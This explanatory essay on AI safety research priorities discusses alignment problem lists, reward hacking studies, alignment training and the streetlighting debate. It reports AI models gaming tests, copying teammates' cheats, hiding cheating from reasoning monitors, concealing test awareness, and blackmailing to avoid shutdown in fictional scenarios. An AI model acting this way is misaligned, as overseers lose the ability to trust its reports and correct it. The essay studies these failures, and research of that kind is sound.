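Critch scores agent foundations much lower for helpfulness than for educational value, because a better theory of decisions could also help advertisers manipulate people. The area can still be a good place to train, and he recommends taking its insights to areas such as interpretability and accountability. Accountability research aims to make people and institutions answer for what their AI systems do. Critch thinks it is very helpful, but so little technical work exists that there isn't much to learn from yet.

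Robustness to distributional shift, the subject of the speech recogniser project, gets his joint lowest score for helpfulness. He argues that progress will mostly let companies release AI sooner. In the comments, Christiano questioned the model of companies behind this. Let $r$ be a system's reliability and $s$ its speed, and suppose a company releases the system once

$$r + s \geq Y$$

Better research on reliability then leads the company to release a slower but more reliable system. Critch replied that reliability matters so much more than anything else that the release rule is closer to $r \geq X$. Under that rule, the company releases a system about as reliable as it would have been anyway, but earlier. So the score of 1/10 depends largely on a claim about how companies decide when to release products, which a student could investigate.

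Rohin Shah also objects that Critch's own reasoning supports higher scores than the 1/10 Critch gives to both preference learning and robustness, and Shah seems right. Critch thinks technical researchers help most by showing in advance that companies could meet demands that governments and the public will later make. Suppose the demand is that chatbots almost never deceive people into thinking they are human. Shah points out that developers would have to train a model to behave that way and then make the behaviour hold in new situations. The first task is close to preference learning and the second is robustness.

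### Core problems with proposed solutions

A writer can also start from the dangers and propose an answer to each, as davidad, a former programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, does in *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* (2023). It covers 13 problems, many familiar from *AGI Ruin*, and explains how his research programme, Safeguarded AI, would deal with each if the programme turns out to be feasible.

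For example, an AI's goals may fail outside training. Testing covers only some of the situations the AI could meet, so davidad wants a mathematical proof that covers all of them. He accepts that nobody knows enough about the world to prove a catastrophe will never happen, and hopes instead for a guaranteed upper limit on its probability.

His answer to power-seeking has several steps. An AI that tries to make success as likely as possible can always gain a little by acquiring more power, so he would cap the score:

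$$\text{score} = \min\big(P(\text{success}),\; 0.98\big)$$

A plan that reaches 98% by ordinary means then scores as well as one that takes over the electricity grid to reach 99.9%. But the AI might still find the second plan first, so davidad adds a penalty for changing the world from how it would have been without powerful AI. The penalty brings back the sushi belt problem, where an agent interfered with a person to keep things as they were. He therefore wants the AI to treat human decisions as deeply uncertain, so that its best way to limit the largest possible change in people's lives should be to leave them alone.

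A beginner can see which fault each step is meant to fix and can challenge any step, as readers did. One asked how an AI could do anything useful under the penalty, since every useful action has knock-on effects on people. Another doubted that anyone could check a proof about a model as large as the world. davidad conceded that existing methods would probably not scale well and said that building a suitable model of the world was the hard part. He added that if the proof gave too weak a guarantee, people would not release the plan, so the failure would be harmless.

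The list has no ratings, and its answers depend heavily on one ambitious programme. Two of them depend on politics, because davidad wants countries to agree on what powerful AI is for and to limit the computing power available for building it.

A list of problems makes it possible to count who is working on what. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) matches research agendas to davidad's problems. It shows 29 aimed at goals that fail outside training, 26 at AI that fools its human supervisors, and none at plans too complex for people to understand. Counts like these make a neglectedness rating less of a guess. But a zero may mean that a problem is neglected, that nobody knows how to start, or that most researchers don't consider it a real problem. The counts are also approximate. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* says its reviewers spent only about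 two hours on each entry.

### How far to trust the ratings

Ratings can differ even when people agree on the facts. Woodside and Hendrycks gave cooperative AI three dots for neglectedness because few researchers worked on it. A commenter replied that Google Scholar had indexed nearly 10,000 papers on multi-agent reinforcement learning in 2020 alone. Whether those papers count as work on cooperative AI depends on how broadly the problem is defined. Critch defines neglect as too little technical progress compared with what is needed, so a field with many researchers could still be neglected.

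These lists also go out of date. In 2022 Woodside and Hendrycks gave transparency one dot for tractability because the field had missed its own targets, such as finding a special function that another person had planted in a model. Researchers have since used sparse autoencoders to find a goal that others had hidden in a model. The same entry includes the criticism that people might label every neuron in a model and still not understand it. That criticism has lasted better, and sceptics made much the same objection to Cammarata in 2026.

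A numerical rating can also make one person's taste look like a measurement. Hendrycks helped write the 2021 paper, the 2022 post and the paper with the dots, so the agreement among them is not independent confirmation. He and his colleagues were already working on power-averseness and moral decision-making, two of the four problems with the highest product. Critch warns that he wrote with essentially no deference to other researchers and that this makes his judgements more likely to be unusual. An undergraduate looking for a thesis topic still thanked him and called his post "super helpful".

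The best defence of ratings is that every list contains judgements about importance, and most writers make them without saying so when they decide what to include. A published score gives critics something definite to dispute. Christiano and Shah could identify where they disagreed with Critch because he had given a score of 1 and explained it. Woodside and Hendrycks recommend a portfolio of problems without claiming that any one outranks the rest, and they expect to drop some areas if they prove intractable.

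A field can spread its work across a portfolio of problems, but a student can usually take on only one at a time. If every student chose a top-rated problem, those problems would soon stop being neglected. Woodside and Hendrycks predicted this for honest AI, which they thought it would be easy to interest other researchers in. A newcomer should therefore check whether the reasons behind a rating still hold before choosing a project.

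## Does work on tractable problems help with the hardest ones?

Researchers who work on today's systems to make future ones safe assume both that their solutions will carry over to an AI that could defeat its overseers and that the worst problems will appear while failure is still harmless. Either assumption can be wrong even if the other is right. A model might give deceptive answers in tests years before it is dangerous, so researchers could study the problem early, but their fix might still fail in a stronger model. Or the fix might keep working but cover only the problems that appeared while failure was still harmless.

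Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls a situation a "dangerous input" if an AI in it could really succeed in going rogue. His plan starts with an AI that follows instructions on safe inputs. This good behaviour then has to extend to dangerous inputs the first time, because nobody can use them for practice.

People who agree about current models still disagree about whether work on tractable problems helps with the hardest ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, calls most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about later ones. He writes that his largest worry in early 2024 was that rewarding AI for results on long tasks in the world would select for misaligned agents. He gave that a 20–25% chance of being catastrophic.

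Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso drew the opposite conclusion and quit his AI safety job. He thinks developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from it, because no single new model will gain a decisive advantage. David Dalrymple ("davidad"), whose list of core problems appeared in the last section, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, agrees that safeguards can improve along with the models. But he says researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode", because the models aren't yet superhuman.

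Reward hacking is a good test of both assumptions because it appears in both kinds of list and researchers have ten years of results on it.

### Reward hacking in the two kinds of list

A cleaning robot that switches off its own vision looks like one designer's mistake. Amodei and colleagues argued in 2016 that such cases have general causes, which machine-learning researchers could study. They described six:

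- An agent sees only part of the world, so designers often reward what its sensors report.
- A complicated agent has more strategies to choose from and more bugs to exploit. In principle, an agent could run arbitrary code from inside the game Super Mario.
- Some rewards depend on abstract ideas that a neural network has learned, and unusual inputs can fool the network.
- A measure may track success only until an agent starts aiming at it, which economists know as Goodhart's law. A robot that earns reward for using cleaning supplies can pour bleach down the drain.
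- A measure can reinforce itself. If popular advertisements appear in larger type, they get more clicks and then appear in larger type still.
- Something physical has to compute the reward, and an agent could tamper with it.

They came close to Yudkowsky's position when they discussed the last cause. If a person supplies the reward, the agent has an incentive to coerce or harm that person. They thought this form of reward hacking would be particularly difficult to avoid.

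Yudkowsky treats the unreliability of human feedback as a basic obstacle. In point 18 of *AGI Ruin*, he argues that no reward signal reliably shows whether an action was aligned, because an AI can also earn a high reward by deceiving or replacing the people who assign it. In point 20, he adds that even raters who haven't been deceived or replaced make regular, predictable mistakes, so an AI that learns exactly what they approve of also learns where they go wrong.

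A small calculation shows where ordinary safety work fits in. Suppose an AI can do a task honestly and earn a reward of 1 with probability $p$. Or it can fake the result, which fools the rater with probability $q$ and otherwise brings a penalty of $c$. Faking pays better on average if

$$q - (1-q)\,c > p, \quad\text{or}\quad q > \frac{p + c}{1 + c}$$

If honest work succeeds 70% of the time and the penalty for getting caught faking equals the reward for success, faking is the better strategy only if it fools the rater more than 85% of the time. A penalty nine times the reward raises that threshold to 97%. Researchers can therefore discourage faking with larger penalties or better checks, as long as the checks catch a reasonable share of it. But if the AI fools the rater 99.9% of the time, the penalty has to be about 300 times the reward, and it grows without limit as the chance of fooling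 the rater approaches 100%. Trained models don't necessarily calculate like this. The example only shows why a method can work against weak systems but fail against one that raters can hardly ever catch.

Amodei and colleagues suggested ten partial remedies and said a full solution seemed very difficult. In one, a second agent looks for situations that the first agent rates highly but a person would rate badly. They noted that the checking agent would have to be more powerful, in some sense, than the one it checks. Many researchers now hope to do the reverse and use weaker, trusted models to watch stronger ones. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, told Transformer that basic versions of this have worked better than he expected, but he thinks a lot will start to break once models are far beyond human ability.

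Amodei and colleagues proposed experiments that build on the "delusion box", an existing test environment in which an agent can distort its own perceptions so that it appears to be earning a high reward. They wanted richer versions in which this possibility arises naturally. In a detailed physics simulation, for instance, an agent might bend the light around itself to change what it sees. A good learning method would keep working on the real goal even when such distortions were possible.

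Another suggestion was the trip wire, a weakness that developers deliberately leave in place and monitor. If the agent exploits it, they stop the agent. Amodei and colleagues conceded that a sufficiently capable agent might recognize the trip wire, avoid it and do less obvious harm elsewhere. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) later predicted "situationally-aware reward hacking", in which a model uses an understanding of its situation to exploit a faulty reward.

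Models can now recognize some tests, and they don't always mention it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an internal state in words and another to rebuild the state from the description. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, they used these descriptions to find cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, the model showed this awareness at a rate above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of them it never mentioned it. The rate in ordinary use was 4%, so some of these results may be barely above noise. Even so, developers can't assume that a model that avoids a trip wire would behave the same way without one.

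### Cheating in training and in teams

In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that a model that learned to reward hack in training became more broadly misaligned. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, cites this paper and three others as evidence that reward hacking can spread from certain tasks to unrelated ones. If cheating on a coding test makes a model behave worse in general, a student who studies such cheating may be studying an early stage of a much larger problem. Such spread also means that a developer who designs rewards carelessly can do damage well beyond the task being trained.

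Another result Vaid describes is closer to Yudkowsky's argument. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) found that a monitor could detect reward hacking in coding tasks by reading a model's written reasoning. They then made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward. Under strong training pressure, the model kept cheating but wrote reasoning that concealed its intention. Yudkowsky had predicted this in point 27. But researchers saw it happen in a system they could safely study, and developers can respond by keeping the monitor out of the reward.

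Vaid's own 17 experiments tested whether cheating spreads between agents without further training. He preregistered them, fixing the design and analysis in advance, and used 20,111 agents running on six frontier models. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade agents to tamper with the tests or write code for particular test inputs. An agent could honestly submit correct code or stop and report the fault, or it could cheat, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer.

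In most of the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' submissions. The system usually labelled each submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. These results are all for GPT-5.6 Luna:

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing from other agents | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
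| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

The rows come from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little. The jump to 94% is far too large for differences between the experiments to explain.

Vaid considers two explanations, that the label acts as permission and that the teammate's code shows agents how to pass. Both probably contribute. Agents who saw no cheat but read a sentence explaining how the system accepted work cheated in 30 of 68 cases. Without that sentence, agents with an empty record cheated in 4 of 68. But rejecting a cheat didn't stop other agents from copying it, which suggests that the method itself was useful to them.

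The cheating also spread in networks of 256 agents where each could see the work of six neighbours. It started with one planted cheater and rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated in 44% of cases, and the others in 2%.

Someone who favours tractable work can point out that these experiments quickly produced possible remedies. In one, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning from an honest agent cut that to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted the cheat, so Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. That may not be true of Claude models in general, as Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues found that an earlier one, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates'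 hacks far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Yudkowsky's side can point to the gap between 7% and 94%. The model and its instructions were the same, and a developer who tested agents one at a time would have missed the problem. Vaid found it because he thought to test teams. Nobody knows how many other conditions would have a similar effect.

The experiments are much weaker evidence about an AI that can fool its raters. The cheats were easy to see, and the AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one bad test. The habit also didn't always last. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.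 In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem.

### Does alignment training carry over?

Developers might avoid chasing each new kind of cheating if they could train a model to behave well for reasons that apply everywhere. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested this at Anthropic. Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. The team measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three such scenarios, which offered it a chance to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They then trained it on different kinds of examples:

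| Training examples | Amount of text | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Situations like the test, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar situations, in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

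The advice examples in the bottom row gave the most interesting result. In them, a user has a dilemma and the AI only talks, while in the test the AI faces the dilemma itself and can act on it with tools. Despite this large difference, training on the advice examples worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about situations like those in the test. It also gave the best overall result on a separate, broader set of alignment checks, where training on test-like situations had not reduced misbehaviour even though it improved the test scores.

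A developer who trained on test-like cases could therefore have made things worse in one respect, by removing a warning sign while most of the problem remained. Something like this happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model. Its blackmail rate fell almost to zero after training on situations resembling the test, but in situations far from that training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer kind of training.

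The quality of the reasons seems to matter. To produce the advice examples, Kutasov and colleagues had Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%. They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well, few of which resembled the test. Training on a large set of these cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefits of this training lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

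Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found a related effect. Before the usual alignment training, they gave models documents about a "Model Spec", a description of how the model should behave. Two models given identical alignment training could then end up with different values, depending on which spec the documents described. Yudkowsky could reasonably take this as support for point 21, because the same good examples were compatible with more than one set of values. But the method also gives developers a way to influence which values a model learns, and he says in point 17 that nobody knows how to do this systematically.

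In December 2026, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who showed that some training carries over but that a common kind mostly doesn't. Lindsey's judgement is a useful check on theirs because most of their experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and he was writing after Anthropic had spent more time with newer models.

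Kutasov and colleagues say they don't believe their methods would reduce the risk that a model learns to reward hack in training that encourages it. Their work therefore doesn't support the hope that good values will protect a model from bad rewards.

There is some direct evidence on reward hacking from much smaller models. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had AI agents search for training methods to reduce ten kinds of failure, including reward hacking. For each kind, the agents worked on three to five benchmarks at once. Their score was the geometric mean of the improvements, where $g_i$ is the share of the gap to a perfect score that a method closes on benchmark $i$:

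$$\text{score} = (g_1\, g_2 \cdots g_n)^{1/n}$$

If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks but only 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 57% and the geometric mean is 40%. If it closes none of the gap on one benchmark, the geometric mean is zero. Using the geometric mean resembles a remedy from the 2016 list, combining several rewards so that an agent can't easily exploit them all.

For all ten failures, the leading methods improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Methods that agents developed on a single benchmark didn't generalise, so the breadth of the target mattered here too, as it did for Claude. But most of the original models had about two to four billion parameters, and a model 4.7 times larger is still far too weak to defeat anyone. Amodei and colleagues also warned that some bad behaviour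 might affect all the rewards together, and an AI able to deceive the people behind every benchmark would affect them all.

### Deliberately misaligned models

Researchers can train a model to have a particular fault rather than wait for bad behaviour to appear by itself. They can then test whether their tools find the fault and whether their methods remove it. They call such a model a "model organism", after the fruit flies and other easily studied species that biologists use. Transformer quotes Hubinger as writing that these models are powerful because "they give us a testing ground for iteration".

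This is the most direct attempt to meet Yudkowsky's three conditions in point 13: researchers must foresee the later problems, produce them early and find solutions that transfer.

Researchers have done best at producing problems, such as getting models to show blackmail, deception and cheating in artificial settings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their method of describing internal states on a deliberately misaligned model. The model tended to give answers that would score highly with the reward model, the program that scores a model's answers. AI agents with access to the descriptions could trace the bad behaviour to this tendency without seeing any of the model's training data. Someone investigating a real failure would often want to do the same.

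A planted fault may still differ from one that develops by itself, since researchers know what they planted and can check the answer. Some situations are hard to produce even in principle, such as the one in point 14, where an AI has a real chance to replace its programmers. Researchers can tell a model a story in which it has that chance, but a model that recognises the story as a test may behave well for that reason. Making the chance real would make the test unsafe.

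Foresight is harder to judge. Amodei and colleagues foresaw in 2016 that agents might see through trip wires, and Yudkowsky foresaw that training against a detector would teach concealment. Both predictions now have evidence in their favour, a better record than one might expect from a field that had no such systems to study. But point 13 requires researchers to foresee all the dangerous problems, and a list of correct predictions can't show that nothing is missing from it. Something can easily be missing. Reward hacking, for example, had been on the lists for a decade, but Vaid thought researchers still knew little about what makes it spread between agents.

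The evidence is weakest on whether solutions transfer. Anthropic's work on blackmail is the best example so far. Researchers elicited the behaviour in fictional scenarios, found training that reduced it and used that training on every production model from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards. They saw improvements, but they were also changing other parts of the training, and they say they have no systematic evidence about how the methods behave as models grow. They also say that models aren't yet capable enough for a tendency to blackmail to be catastrophic, so the example doesn't show whether the solution would transfer to models that are.

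So deliberately misaligned models only partly meet Yudkowsky's conditions, but they are still worth building. A method that can't find a planted fault is unlikely to find a subtler one that nobody knows about, and researchers can test for this with little effort.

### What would count as evidence

Take the best result in Vaid's experiments, the 84 cases in which Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test. If the cases were independent and the model had a probability $r$ of cheating in each, the chance of seeing no cheating would be

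$$(1 - r)^{84}$$

This is 5% when $r$ is about 3.5%. A clean record therefore doesn't rule out a model that cheats once in every thirty cases or so. The real uncertainty is larger, because Vaid usually ran 14 problems six times each instead of using 84 different ones. More tests would lower this upper limit, but only for programming problems like these. They couldn't set a limit for situations where the model could take control of its own evaluation, because none of the tests involve such a situation.

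This is why neither success nor failure on safe inputs today can prove whether alignment will hold on the first critical try. If a model cheats on coding tests now, for example, its developers might fix the problem in later models well before it matters.

Part of the disagreement is about how suddenly AI capabilities will improve, rather than about alignment methods. Garriga-Alonso expects many chances to learn because new models are expensive and improve gradually, so none will suddenly be able to overpower everyone. Someone who accepts this can agree with most of Yudkowsky's technical points and still expect a good outcome. Evidence about sudden gains in capability might change that person's mind in a way that experiments on reward hacking won't.

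A critical point may also come without any open struggle. Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave their automated researchers only problems with objective benchmarks, partly for safety. They cite an argument by Bowkis and colleagues that an automated researcher can be dangerous on tasks where people can't easily judge the work, because its mistakes may go unnoticed. If a misaligned model did such research on how to align its successor, it might pass on its faults, and later models would start from a worse position. Developers could miss the moment when they should have stopped the model.

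Some results would still justify a real change of view. The case for tractable work would be stronger if researchers fixed a method in advance, predicted how well it would work on the next few generations of models, and were proved right by tests that other people designed. A large jump in capability between two of those generations would make this evidence much more convincing. The case would also be stronger if weak overseers reliably caught a much stronger model trying to fool them, in a field where someone else knew the right answers.

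Yudkowsky's view would be better supported if a method worked for several generations of models and then failed after a modest gain in capability. It would be worse still if a model passed checks of both its behaviour and its internal states, and later turned out to have been hiding a goal that nobody had planted. A steady decline in what overseers can see would also support his view, and there are early signs of one. Lindsey notes OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

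Newcomers can run a small version of the prediction test themselves. They could take a published method for reducing reward hacking in a two-billion-parameter model, write down how well they expect it to work on larger models and on kinds of cheating its designers hadn't considered, and then test it on both without modifying it. If it fails, they should be able to say whether the model's size or the new kind of cheating caused the failure.

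## How the choice of list shapes what people work on

Newcomers can finish tests like that one only if they stay in the field long enough. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, John Wentworth (2024) argues that the people who stay are mostly the ones who chose easy problems. He uses the word "streetlighting" for working on a problem because it is easy to study rather than because solving it matters most. The name comes from a joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight, because that's where the light is.

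Yudkowsky makes the same complaint in point 38 of *AGI Ruin*. Wentworth assumes that most of the field is streetlighting (working on problems because they are easy, not because they are important) and tries to explain how this happened. He refers readers who doubt the premise to other essays, including Soares's.

### Alice, Bob and Carol

Alice and Bob, two imaginary graduates of similar computer science courses, each join a training programme or get a short grant. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI to reveal what it knows. She learns why it is hard, correctly sees that she isn't making progress, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate, a proposal to have AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge who is right. After a few months he has some small results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him.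 They can easily see that he has made progress on something, but it's much harder to measure whether his work affects humanity's chances of survival.

The first list someone reads may influence which of these two they resemble. A reader of a research-agenda list is likely to start as Bob did, while a reader of *AGI Ruin* is more likely to try something like ELK.

The selection effect is easy to work out with invented numbers. Suppose 50 newcomers start on each kind of problem. In each round of funding, someone on a hard problem has a 10% chance of a result that earns renewal, and someone on an easier problem has a 70% chance. Everyone else leaves. If $n$ people start and each has a chance $p$ of renewal, the average number left after $k$ rounds is

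$$n\,p^k$$

| | Hard problems | Easier problems |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50 | 50 |
| After one round | 5 | 35 |
| After two rounds | 0.5 | 24.5 |

If people succeed or fail independently, there is about a 60% chance that nobody is left on the hard problems. The formula doesn't include the value of the problems, so the table would be the same if solving the hard ones were worth a thousand times as much as solving the easier ones, or nothing. Wentworth grants that the easy problems might be the right ones to work on. So this model predicts a field full of people like Bob whether or not Bob chose well.

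The same arithmetic suggests a limit on what any list can do. Suppose a persuasive difficulty list leads 90 of the 100 newcomers to start on hard problems. After two rounds, an average of 0.9 of them remain, compared with 4.9 of the ten who started on easier ones. Suppose instead that 50 start on each, but funders renew 40% of the people on hard problems each round, perhaps because they count a careful account of a failed attempt as a result. Then an average of eight people remain on hard problems. On these numbers, changing the rule for renewal keeps far more people on hard problems than changing what newcomers read.

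Carol, by contrast, turns away from the hard problem without anyone stopping her funding. She starts on ELK and notices that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. In extreme cases this would make a problem undetectable, and she would lose the feedback she needs to improve her method. She considers doing without accurate sensors, but within seconds she sees no way to begin and goes back to an easier problem. Wentworth calls this flinching away and thinks she justifies it afterwards. She may say that the full problem is impossible without some simplifying assumption, that partial progress is still useful, or that near-term AI will solve the rest. Most often, he thinks, she just doesn't consider whether her work helps to align a superintelligence, because the people around her treat it as useful.

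One commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* doubted that researchers flinch from the hard problems, since people in the field get credit for pointing out new difficulties. Another replied that researchers had more or less admitted it five years earlier, saying that the real problems were too hard and that they had to eat and have friends. The claim is hard to test because Wentworth also says that anyone argued out of one excuse will promptly find another, so a sincere and correct defence of easier work would look the same to him as a rationalisation.

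He also applies the idea of selection to companies. In his hypothetical story, a chief executive called Sam wants to win the race to AGI and needs a safety strategy. "Eliezer" tells him that alignment is very hard and incompatible with racing. "Paul" has a view that might permit racing if read loosely. Sam adopts Paul's view, and the version that spreads through the company is more favorable to racing than anything Paul believes. If real companies behave like this, an account of the problem can become standard reading because it suits the employer.

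### When leaving a hard problem is right

A reviewer of the post wrote about a year later that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is researchers correctly prioritising problems by how tractable they are. The reviewer thought streetlighting was sometimes a real problem, but that most of the post reflected a difference in taste between Wentworth, who likes physics-style approaches, and the average alignment researcher.

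One commenter sympathised with the drunk, because keys that are under the light can at least be found. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the keys are under the light, where he would find them 90% of the time, and a 90% chance that they are in the dark park, where he would find them only 5% of the time. Searching under the light succeeds 9% of the time (0.10 × 0.90) and searching the park 4.5% (0.90 × 0.05), so he should search under the light even though the keys are probably in the park. He should switch only if the chance that they are under the light falls below about 5%. In the joke, however, he knows they aren't under the light. Wentworth thinks most easier alignment work is like searching there anyway, and his critics don't, so they still disagree about whether tractable work helps with the hardest problems.

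Leo Gao objected in the comments that most work in any field is poor, and that AI capabilities advanced quickly anyway. Wentworth accepted this, but said that in alignment the poor work is also the most popular. Gao answered that popularity had been a bad guide in capabilities research too, where many academics disliked GPT-2 and almost nobody noticed an early paper on scaling laws, which describe how models improve with size. The two found some common ground when Wentworth said that interpretability would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seems to have. He therefore has no general objection to work that gives quick feedback, which interpretability does more than most.

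Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel also defended mainstream work. He helped organise ILIAD, a theory conference that Wentworth holds up as a good example. He considers research on debate and on overseeing AI vital, and thinks demonstrations of alarming behaviour probably influence policy more than long conceptual essays do. He believes theoretical research is neglected, and worries that sweeping attacks on everyone else will make it harder to win support for it.

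Alice may have been right to move to governance. One commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* thought that both her move and Bob's incremental progress on debate were good, at least if the risk from AI is moderate. Another thought the known objections to ELK and debate were too weak to rule out either, and that people often give up at the first apparent obstacle. A third guessed that stubbornness has done as much harm as streetlighting, and pointed to research agendas from 2018 that have made little progress since. Theorists disagree about which parts of alignment are hard, so most of them must be wrong, and someone who persists with the wrong problem can lose years. Readers of difficulty lists face this risk in particular. Christiano disputes much of *AGI Ruin*, and a newcomer who picks a point to work on can't easily tell whether it will turn out to matter.

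A list of difficulties might even push people towards easier work. A researcher once supported by MIRI wrote that when MIRI in effect declared defeat, many people concluded that its whole approach was hopeless. MIRI's pessimism can also lead people to think that if it is right, everyone is doomed anyway, so they might as well assume it is wrong. A reader of *AGI Ruin* who reasons this way could then choose Bob's problem.

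People who leave seldom write about it, whatever their reason. One commenter compared this with cognitive neuroscience, where researchers wasted a great deal of effort repeating studies that others had left unreported because they found nothing. In the invented example, 45 of the 50 people on hard problems leave after the first round. If each wrote two pages on what they tried, the next 50 could start somewhere else.

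### What newcomers go on to do

The most detailed figures come from MATS, a fellowship that pairs people entering AI safety with experienced mentors for about 12 weeks. They are relevant first to Wentworth's account of who enters the field. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most useful ways of doing good, and Wentworth blames its university clubs for recruiting fairly ordinary science and engineering undergraduates. He thinks these students lack the years of technical study that would let them see how to approach the hard problems.

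The critical reviewer said Wentworth was wrong about the backgrounds of MATS scholars. A commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* who gave MATS's perspective supplied numbers. Undergraduates had made up only about 20% of scholars in roughly the last four programmes, and about half of accepted applicants were working professionals. Personal recommendations brought in the most applicants, and AI safety student groups came sixth. Of 72 alumni MATS surveyed in 2024, 40% had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, 40% a master's and 20% a doctorate. So Wentworth seems to be wrong about who gets into this programme. His claim about skill could still be right, because a professional with a master's degree may know much less applied mathematics than a physicist.

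Most alumni stay in the field. In the same survey, 49% were working or interning on alignment or on controlling AI, another 29% were doing alignment research independently, and 1.4% were working on AI capabilities. About 68% had published alignment research, most commonly as a post on LessWrong. Fewer than half of the alumni replied, and those with good news may have been more likely to reply. But MATS has since reported that about 80% of all alumni work directly in AI safety or security.

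MATS didn't report these figures by research area, so we can't tell from them whether people like Alice leave and people like Bob stay. The closest figure to a renewal rate also combines all research areas. According to MATS's *Winter 2024*, 72% of the fellows in that cohort who applied for an extension got one, which is close to the rate invented above for easier problems.

Applications are more informative. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the numbers for summer 2026, when applicants could choose more than one track:

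| Track | Applicants | Offers | Share offered a place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 1,683 | 107 | 6.4% |
| Theory | 687 | 36 | 5.2% |
| Policy and strategy | 445 | 17 | 3.8% |
| Technical governance | 373 | 20 | 5.4% |
| Compute infrastructure | 277 | 6 | 2.2% |
| Everyone | 2,203 | 126 | 5.7% |

About 76% of applicants to MATS chose the empirical track and 31% chose theory. Only 19 of the 126 offers went to people who had not chosen the empirical track. Selection by MATS explains very little of this imbalance, because applicants already favored the empirical track and the success rates for empirical work and theory were similar. Applicants may have shied away from theory, or guessed that the empirical track had more places and led to more jobs. Earlier selection, for example by university supervisors, may also have shaped who applied.

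The tracks are also an imperfect measure of difficulty. Wentworth says that theorists are not the only people who make progress on hard problems, and the empirical track includes interpretability.

The way MATS scored empirical applicants gave an advantage to people who already worked on what its mentors work on. With each part marked out of 100, the score was

$$0.50\,m\,R + 0.35\,T + 0.15\,S$$

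where $R$ is research skill, $T$ technical execution and $S$ soft skills. The multiplier $m$ was 1 if the applicant's experience matched the research they had applied for directly, 0.85 if it was adjacent and 0.60 if it was distant. Someone with perfect marks and distant experience, as a physicist might have, scored 80 instead of 100. Only about the top 600 went on to the next stage. A 12-week programme has good reason to want relevant experience, but a rule like this tends to reproduce the present mix of research in the next cohort.

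The best support in the data for Wentworth's model comes from a coding test. MATS (2026) analysed several years of selection and found that the test predicted who got in. A randomly chosen admitted applicant had a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one 70–78% of the time. Among those admitted, however, scores had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings of their work. The pattern held in three cohorts. Selectors seem to have rewarded what they could easily measure, though the correlation may be low partly because weak coders had already been rejected. MATS (2026) recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight, so selectors can correct this kind of mistake if they keep records.

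### Lists, jobs and mentors

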